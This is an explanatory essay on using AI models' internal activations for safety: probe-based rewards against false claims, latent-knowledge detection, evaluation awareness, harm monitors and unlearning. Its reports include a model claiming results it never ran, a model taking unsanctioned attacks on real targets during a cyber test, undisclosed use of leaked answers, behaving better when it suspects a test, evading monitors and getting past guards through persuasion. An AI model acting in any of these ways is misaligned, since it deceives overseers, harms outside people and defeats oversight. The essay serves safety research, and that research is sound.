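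Gemma then reconsidered each unsupported claim. The prompt presented the claim as one that a grader had flagged in a student's answer, and Gemma had to maintain, correct or retract it in a short continuation. It maintained 39% of these false claims. It tried to correct 48%, but Gemini judged only 15% of the corrections successful. It retracted 13%, and about 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

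These labels trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

| Probe | What it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens belong to the same claim | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction succeeds | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction succeeds | 0.88 |

These probes are more elaborate than the linear probes in most of the earlier experiments. The localization probe is a four-layer network, and the others combine information from many tokens. The classification probe scored 0.94 on claims that Gemini had located, but in use it has to work on claims located by the localization probe. In the final system, at the chosen threshold, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false claims.

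The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded responses more likely. For each flagged claim, Gemma wrote 32 continuations. A frozen copy of the original Gemma read each one, and the correction or retraction probe scored it from that copy's activations. The frozen copy also judged in writing whether the continuation was readable and specific. Maintaining a claim received no reward, and a good retraction received less than a good correction because retractions are easier to learn.

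Training ran for 360 steps. The team estimates that rewards for the first 300 cost $3,818 in computing time, while Gemini's searches alone would have cost at least $344,064.

The results depended heavily on the labels. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers rewarded Gemma according to its own written grades, and it became more likely to make false claims. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labeled corrections raised the success rate of corrections by only 2 to 4 points, though the researchers didn't try it at the scale of the reinforcement learning.

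### Where the 58% reduction comes from

On 999 new prompts, the full system, which combines the trained model with probes that keep running while it writes, reduced false claims by 58%. When the probes flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible corrections or retractions, and the reward probes help choose one. The system inserts it into the answer, and the model continues from there.

The team calculates the reduction as

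$$1 - \frac{H + W - C - R}{H_0}$$

Here $H_0$ is the number of false claims per answer from the original model, and $H$ the number in the new answers. $C$ and $R$ are the false claims that the inserted notes correct and retract, and $W$ is the number of true claims that they wrongly change. The published results give

$$1 - \frac{9.57 + 0.90 - 1.17 - 1.93}{17.53} \approx 0.58$$

They also show where the reduction comes from:

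| Source | False claims removed per answer | Share of the original 17.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 1.8 | 10% |
| The model makes fewer still once notes appear in its answer | 6.2 | 35% |
| Retractions | 1.9 | 11% |
| Corrections | 1.2 | 7% |
| True claims wrongly changed | −0.9 | −5% |
| Total | 10.2 | 58% |

The trained model alone, without the probes, therefore accounts for 10 points. It made almost exactly as many claims as the original, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The largest drop was 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

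Inserting notes into the text accounts for the largest share of the reduction in false claims, and this effect doesn't depend entirely on training. When the original model wrote the notes, false claims in the surrounding text still fell by 26%, even though only about a fifth of its notes on false claims succeeded. The model seems to write more cautiously when its answer already contains a few doubts, and correcting an early mistake also prevents later claims that would have built on it.

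A retraction leaves the false claim in the text and follows it with something like "I'm not familiar with that specific paper", which adds no correct information. Some corrections add little more. In one example that Gemini graded as fixed, the model withdrew an invented 2010 study on cancer cells and cited "numerous studies" instead. Other corrections supply the right fact, as when the model wrote that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series and then corrected the number to seven.

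The table's second-to-last row shows a side effect of the reward. Before training, Gemma maintained roughly a third of the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake. After training, it maintained almost none, as one would expect when maintaining a claim is never rewarded. The damage is limited only because the probes flag about one true claim per answer.

When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the trained model wrongly retracted the case itself and then kept interrupting its answer with claims that it had never heard of the case. Prasad and colleagues found this kind of breakdown in about 3% of answers.

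### Who graded the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search produced the training labels and also graded the final answers, prompted in much the same way for both, so the grader wasn't independent. If Gemini systematically accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes would learn to accept it, training would reward it, and the final evaluation would count it as true. The result isn't memorization, though, because the test prompts were new.

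The researchers manually checked more than 500 randomly chosen labels with their own searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. Gemini also compared the two models' answers without being told which model wrote each one. It preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so any loss of quality was too small for Gemini to detect. Using a different grader, or having people check a few hundred of the final answers, would be a stronger test of the 58% figure.

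### Whether the missed claims improved

The results also test the limits derived earlier. The probes caught 62% of the original model's false claims, and the final system corrected or retracted 58% of those it caught. If it had worked only on flagged claims, it would have removed about $0.62 \times 0.58 = 36\%$ of all false claims, before subtracting the damaged true claims. It removed 58% of them, so something other than these repairs must also have reduced the number of false claims.

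Subtracting the caught claims from the total shows how many false claims the probes missed:

| System | Caught, per answer | Missed, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| Trained model, no notes inserted | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Original model, notes inserted | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained model, best notes inserted | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Training alone reduced false claims of the kind the probes catch by 12% and of the kind they miss by about 7%. The second reduction is small but appeared in all three runs. It is also a little surprising, because the reward applied only to the notes the model wrote about flagged claims, not to its original answers. Some of the caution in those notes carried over to the model's ordinary writing.

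With notes inserted, missed claims fell by 37%. The answers contained about 7% fewer claims overall, which explains only a small part of the drop. An edit that acts only on flagged claims could not have reduced missed claims directly, but a note about one claim can influence everything the model writes afterward.

These counts come from different answers, so they don't show the same false claim disappearing. Some claims the probes would have missed may have become claims they catch. But the counts in both columns fell, so claims moving from one column to the other can't alone explain the result.

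A model can become more cautious without learning more facts. Gemini's searches brought outside facts into the project, but during reinforcement learning Gemma received only the probes' scores, which depend on activations. If Gemma represents a popular misconception the same way as a fact, the probes can't distinguish them, and training may reward Gemma for "correcting" something to the misconception. The probes can't be used to check a claim against a source, though they could learn some general patterns from 5 million labels, for instance that very specific citations are often invented.

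Training seems mostly to have made the model offer corrections that it could already produce but rarely did. In a single attempt, the original model fixed about 4% of the false claims that the probes caught. When the reward probes chose from 256 of its attempts, the share rose to 14%. The trained model fixed about 17% in a single attempt.

Gemma's written grades were worse than the probes at selecting among its own attempts. When the grades were used to pick the best of 256 attempts, the picks corrected or retracted 22% of caught claims, compared with 34% when the probes were used. The probes had learned from over 600,000 graded examples and Gemma's written grades hadn't, so this comparison overstates what Gemma "knew", but it shows that the activations contained useful information that was missing from the grades.

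Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post suggests three reasons a model might not use such information. The model may be uncertain whether the task calls for facts or fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. The part that checks a fact may be poorly connected to the part that writes it. Retraining could help with all three, but it can't make a probe detect an error that leaves no trace in the model's activations.

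### Whether training spoils the detector

The main objection to training a model against a detector is that the model can learn to satisfy the detector without changing its behavior. For example, it might keep making false claims but represent them in a way the detector doesn't recognize. The detector's readings would improve even though the claims were still false, and researchers would have lost a tool for checking the model. Some people in AI safety call training on internal signals "the most forbidden technique" for this reason.

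Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts part of the objection in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He writes that if training adjusts the weights by following gradients back through the probe, the model will learn to fool the probe. *Features as Rewards* avoids this with the frozen copy. The model being trained writes a note, the frozen copy reads it, and the probe takes only the frozen copy's activations as input. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward by changing its own representations unless it also changes the text it writes.

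The model could still find wording that the probes score too highly. Prasad and colleagues say their results show the method working so far, but that more optimization might change this. The evidence that it has worked so far is fairly good. By Gemini's grades, the share of caught claims that the model handled properly in a single attempt rose from 17% to 52%, which wouldn't have happened if it had only learned to score well on the probes. The reward probes were also equally good for choosing notes whether applied to the trained model's activations or the original's, with about 55% handled properly either way.

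The classification probe also kept working, but that says less about the objection. Nothing in the training rewarded the model for avoiding its alarms.

A probe's accuracy before training is not enough to predict whether it will stay reliable during training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) used an activation probe to reward a model for writing useful training tasks, and found that the probe's accuracy and calibration didn't determine whether the training would succeed.

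Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, defends work on these methods in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that experiments should determine whether internal signals are worse stand-ins than behavior. He worries more about periodically retraining the probe during training than about keeping it frozen, because retraining would pressure the model to become hard to probe at all. After training against a frozen probe, researchers could probably fit a new one.

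A commenter replying to Nanda argues for keeping some detectors out of training entirely. If a model seems to misbehave less after training on its internal signals, the improvement might be real or the signals might just have become harder to read, and distinguishing the two requires a detector that wasn't used in training. McGrath similarly proposes using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. This works only if a model that learns to evade the first set doesn't also evade the second. Another commenter expects that with reinforcement learning, the model would evade both.

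*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) offers some early evidence from models trained on a task where they could earn full reward either by opening a forbidden file or by learning an honest rule. Training penalized an internal direction associated with cheating, and the penalty kept the rate of opening the file at or below 0.004. The models solved the task honestly at a rate of 0.71 when the direction came from the frozen original model, and 0.48 to 0.60 when it came from the model in training. The original probe became less reliable in some cases, as the objection predicts, but a newly fitted probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage tested.

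That gives some support to Nanda's guess about frozen probes. Fitting a new probe requires new labels, though. These are easy to get when a log records whether the model opened a file, but labeling false claims in long answers would require paying for the searches again.

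## Relying on a model's latent knowledge for safety

Labels are hardest to get when an AI system understands a situation better than the people supervising it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that picture, the system may have to represent the tampering, and the researchers want it to report what it represents.

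ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* defines the goal as getting models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. But people can only grade answers they can check. If the questions are about a vault monitored by cameras, a system that reports what it represents about the vault would get good grades, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two give the same answers until somebody fakes what the cameras show, so the grades can't show which one training has produced. A truth probe has the same weakness if it is trained only on statements that the model classifies correctly.

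For every training strategy it had thought of, ARC could describe a case in which the model would give bad answers despite having the latent knowledge to give good ones. These are worst cases, which may or may not come up in practice. ARC ran a contest for new ideas in early 2022 and later reported awarding $70,000 for proposals from eight people.

It isn't always clear when a model "knows" something. Commenters on ARC's announcement of the report discussed a system that feeds the camera a simulation of what people expect to see. One argued that if the system predicts the same future for the real diamond and the fake one, it no longer knows about the difference. Another replied that the system knew about the tampering because it had planned it. If both are right, a detector has to read the activations while the system is planning, because the knowledge may be gone afterward.

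### Which dangers require the model to know

Some dangers can only arise if the model knows something, and others need no knowledge at all:

| Danger | What the model has to know |
|---|---|
| Lying | That its statement is false |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | That it could do better |
| Planting a vulnerability in code | That the code is vulnerable |
| Overlooking a vulnerability in code | Nothing |
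| Making an honest mistake | Nothing |
| Causing harm it does not foresee | Nothing |

A detector of a model's latent knowledge could in principle cover the first three rows, but no such detector could cover the last three, because there the model lacks the knowledge to be detected.

An example from the first row appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's account of how it tested the models. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second of two strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. The model had no tools for running code, so the claim was false. Anthropic read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which converts activations into a written explanation. At the words "wins decisively", it produced the explanation that the model "never actually ran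 it in the session".

This is the kind of case that Christiano and colleagues hoped for, but it doesn't show how many lies the method would miss. Anthropic mostly applied it to transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Some lies can also be detected without looking at the activations. When a system prompt asked Mythos 5.1 to support false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, the model recognized in its written reasoning that they were false and then went along with them.

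To check for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic used a grader model to examine 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of it. The grader had access only to the transcripts' text, so it could have missed underperformance that left no trace there, and a good detector would be most useful in those cases.

### When the model has come to see an act as acceptable

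A model can represent what it is doing without representing it as wrong. In one pattern that Anthropic found, the model takes a consequential action the user didn't ask for, while its activations represent the user as having approved it. A detector for unauthorized actions might not fire, because the model represents the action as authorized. In another pattern, the model represents an act as against the rules but describes it as routine, and a detector is much more likely to catch that.

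A July 2026 security incident shows how much this can matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network while internet access was on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

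In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

The model could give the right answer when asked and still act as though it were false. Similarly, the models Yang and Jia studied rarely retracted answers that they contradicted in a separate conversation. Järviniemi and colleagues analyzed behavior and written reasoning, which can't show whether Mythos 5 represented its targets as real during the attack. If it didn't, a detector for intended harm would not have flagged the attack.

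One partial solution is to detect facts and leave the judgment to people. A detector could look for a representation that a server belongs to somebody outside the test, and a fixed rule could then forbid the attack even if the model judges it acceptable. This fails if the model has also concluded that the server is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that its environment isn't real.

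### Steering a model to treat a test as real

If a model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, evaluators have a good reason to edit that recognition. They want to know what the model would do if it believed the situation were real, so changing its belief is the purpose of the edit.

The problem seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the newest system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from automated behavioral tests, a judge concluded that the model's activations linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice or action, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction.

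peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect in one artificial environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If this holds more widely, somebody who tests Fable 5.2 in an obvious benchmark could badly underestimate how often it cheats elsewhere. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the model may have read the line as a hint to behave.

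Steering can also push a model toward treating a test as real. Anthropic tried this on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by suppressing directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and pretending to be aligned. According to the online summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, but the edits had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The model may have cooperated more because it had been behaving better when it suspected a test, or because the vectors make it more compliant whatever it believes about the test, as some refusal directions do.

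*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing evaluation awareness barely changed the model's self-preservation score, whereas steering toward awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. According to the paper, suppression should have raised the score if the model had been hiding a stronger bias. But words suggesting awareness appeared at a rate of only 0.8% before the model was steered toward awareness, so there may have been little awareness to suppress.

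To interpret such results, researchers need to know how much recognition the edit removed. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model that makes this easier to measure. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its written reasoning but to keep the symbol. The table shows how often § appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of that family:

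| Prompts | No other statement | Told "evaluation" | Told "not an evaluation" | Steered toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90.6% |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Steering almost eliminated the symbol where it was already uncommon, but barely reduced it on exam questions, the most obvious tests. Adding a sentence to the prompt worked much better. This suggests that steering may be least effective where evaluators need it most. However, the team chose the steering strength to avoid damaging the model's performance, and stronger steering might have reduced the symbol further.

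Even a perfect edit would leave the test as unrealistic as before. Steering might make a model treat a simulated company as real, but the company would still have the same few employees and conveniently placed secrets. The model's behavior there predicts its behavior in ordinary use only if the situations are alike. Making the test more realistic addresses both problems, since it gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested and makes its behavior more relevant to ordinary use.

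### Training a model to report that it recognizes a test

Evaluators could also make latent knowledge explicit by training a model to tell them when it recognizes a test. They can't count on the model to volunteer it. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterward, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned it unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Counting only the unprompted mentions would have made the newer model seem less aware.

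The § symbol is a trained report of this kind, although the researchers wanted to study awareness that a model doesn't put into words. It still carried over to some of the awareness that the original model expressed. The trained model was more likely to add § when the original Qwen remarked that the same prompt looked like a test question (correlation 0.42).

The method failed for another kind of awareness. The original model sometimes remarked that a request seemed designed to test its safety, but these remarks had a slightly negative correlation with § (−0.09). On a set of agent tasks that tempt models to misbehave, the original model made such remarks in 13.5% of cases, while the trained model added § in only 0.2%. That rate rose only to 0.4% when the prompt explicitly stated that the task was an evaluation. The habit of reporting this information had not carried over from benchmark questions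 to agent tasks.

The training data may explain part of this. Nobody could label what the model believed about each prompt, so Donnelly and colleagues favored answers with § on benchmarks and answers without it on WildChat. The model could have learned partly to report benchmark formatting. Formatting isn't the whole explanation, given the drop to under 1% when the prompt denied that it was an evaluation. Still, this is a small version of ARC's problem, since the training labels can't separate a report of the model's belief from a prediction of the label.

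Reading the activations directly didn't work reliably either. The team tested three methods that had no information about what § meant:

- Linear probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts.
- The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely, reached 0.717.
- Activation Oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about activations, reached 0.632.

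These figures are for the best version of each method, which the team chose using the same results, so they are probably a little high. But § misses some awareness, so some apparent detector errors may be errors in the label.

The steering direction in the table was no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUROC of 0.485. On WildChat, steering with it cut the rate of § from 14.8% to 0.9%, but its AUROC as a detector was only 0.477. An evaluator could therefore have a vector that strongly changes how a model treats tests but be unable to use it to tell which tests the model had recognized.

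### Using the harmfulness signal as a safeguard

A monitor outside the model can act on a signal that doesn't affect the model's own response. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activations at the end of the instruction are more similar to those for harmful requests or harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content, on harmful requests that had got past the chat model. They report that for requests that used persuasion techniques on Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. On other techniques, Latent Guard was competitive and sometimes better. It also helped identify harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused, and it kept working after fine-tuning had taught the chat model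 to accept harmful requests.

That is a useful result, and an extra check based on activations the model already computes should cost little. But the persuasion requests are all harmful, so 75% accuracy means that Latent Guard misses one in four. If each new attempt had an independent 25% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried four times would succeed at least once with a probability of

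$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 0.68$$

An attacker who finds a type of request that the guard misses can keep using it, so real attempts aren't independent. The guard also depends on the model recognizing harm in the request. Someone who splits a dangerous project into ordinary chemistry questions may never send a message that the model represents as harmful.

### Removing a capability by suppressing a feature

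Developers might also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to build weapons, by suppressing the features associated with it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* tests this idea on a harmless subject, the French language. Ablating a single French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output. The model could still understand French, and its score on general reasoning questions was unaffected.

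The edited model may stop writing French but still understand it, in which case it can presumably use what it reads in a French document and answer in English. A test of whether it writes French would miss this. Similarly, a model edited to suppress a dangerous subject might no longer write a recipe when asked but still correct one that a user has written. Safety depends on whether the user can get the help, and testing one kind of output isn't enough to determine this.

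Other ways of making models forget have a similar weakness. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal features of models that had supposedly unlearned certain data, classes or concepts. The features often still distinguished the forgotten material. The unlearning methods had mainly disrupted the match between those features and the final layer, which turns them into an answer. Simple fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back.

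Suppression could still be worthwhile in a model that people can use only through a company's servers, because those users can't undo the edit. It is much weaker protection for a model whose weights are public. In either case, developers should test whether the capability returns when users ask for it in another form. If the weights are public, they should also test whether it returns after fine-tuning.

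### Whether latent knowledge becomes more useful as models improve

Latent knowledge is attractive mainly because it could reveal wrongdoing that is hard to find by reading a model's output. A model that is deceiving its supervisors can produce misleading text, but it usually still has to keep track of the facts it is hiding. More capable models also know more, so they should recognize a larger share of lies, vulnerabilities and dangerous requests, which would raise $r$ in the reach formula. The jump in test recognition between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is consistent with this, as is Aamir and Bin Adil's finding that the best detector of giving in to users came from one of the larger models they tested.

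A high $r$ helps only if the detector keeps up with the model, and counting the detector's misses requires external labels. More capable models may also be harder to monitor. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Because this evidence concerns text rather than activations, it strengthens the case for examining activations too, but it also adds to the concern about what people might miss.

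Steering may become harder with scale. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small experiment that steered Gemma 3 models of different sizes toward "owl" while asking them what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). Smaller models gave the wrong answer, while larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The paper warns against relying on steering to suppress test awareness, but suggests that a hazy inference such as "this is a test" may be easier to change than a well-known fact. Because the experiment used simple vectors and very few questions, it is a reason to run better tests but not evidence of a general limit.

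A model might also notice the steering itself. In theory, this depends on how far the push stands out from ordinary variation in the activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, express this as

$$\text{detectability} = \alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations normally vary. In the simplest case, $v$ has length 1 and readings along it vary independently of everything else, so this is just the strength divided by the usual spread. A push of 6 where the spread is 2 has a detectability of 3, and a push of 1 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

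To test whether models can learn this, the researchers fine-tuned seven of them to report when a vector had been added and which concept it represented. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of the vectors. Afterward, Qwen2.5-32B detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts left out of training and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the models reported a vector when none had been added.

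In tests, Gemma 2 9B detected most vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those produced by the method used in its training, but almost none of the others. Learning to detect vectors also lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 73.9% to 51.1%.

Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and each was easier to mislead after the training. For Gemma, the share of answers matching the intended wrong one rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent.

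A model that detects steering is a problem for evaluators even if it doesn't resist. Ordinary users rarely use steered models, so a model that notices steering has a good clue that researchers are studying it. A steering vector meant to hide a test from the model could therefore reveal the test. These models learned to notice steering only because someone trained them to, but it would be risky to assume that future models can't learn to do so in other ways.

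### What a safety argument has to show

A developer who relies on a detector should report how often it misses, using cases labeled by something other than the model or the detector. Logs can provide some of these labels. In the browser game example, the model had no tool for running code, so it must have invented its results. Anthropic also gives models coding tasks in which the solution has leaked into the files, and checks whether they disclose using it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosure 70.1% of the time. A developer could run a concealment detector on many such cases and count how often it fails to flag them.

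The number of cases limits what such a test can establish. If a detector catches all 30 known lies in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require it to catch about 300 out of 300. Even then, the result applies only to lies like those in the test, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes show how easily a detector can fail on a new kind.

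The developer also needs a second safeguard that catches what the first one misses. If $m_1$ is the share of dangerous cases that the first safeguard misses, and $m_{2|1}$ is the share of *those* that the second one also misses, then

$$\text{share that gets past both} = m_1 \times m_{2|1}$$

A developer who combines two safeguards has to test them on the same requests and publish the overlap, because their separate miss rates don't determine how many requests get past both. On the persuasion requests, Latent Guard missed 25% and Llama Guard missed 82.2%. If their misses are unrelated, about 21% of the requests get past both. If Llama Guard catches only requests that Latent Guard also catches, the figure stays at 25%. If it catches only requests that Latent Guard misses, the figure falls to about 7%.

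Two detectors that read the same model's activations will probably miss many of the same things, because neither can find knowledge that the model lacks. Test suites, searches, human review and limits on what the model can access fail for different reasons. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Models sometimes break out of closed environments, but a closed network that holds protects people outside the test even if the model is convinced that they aren't real.
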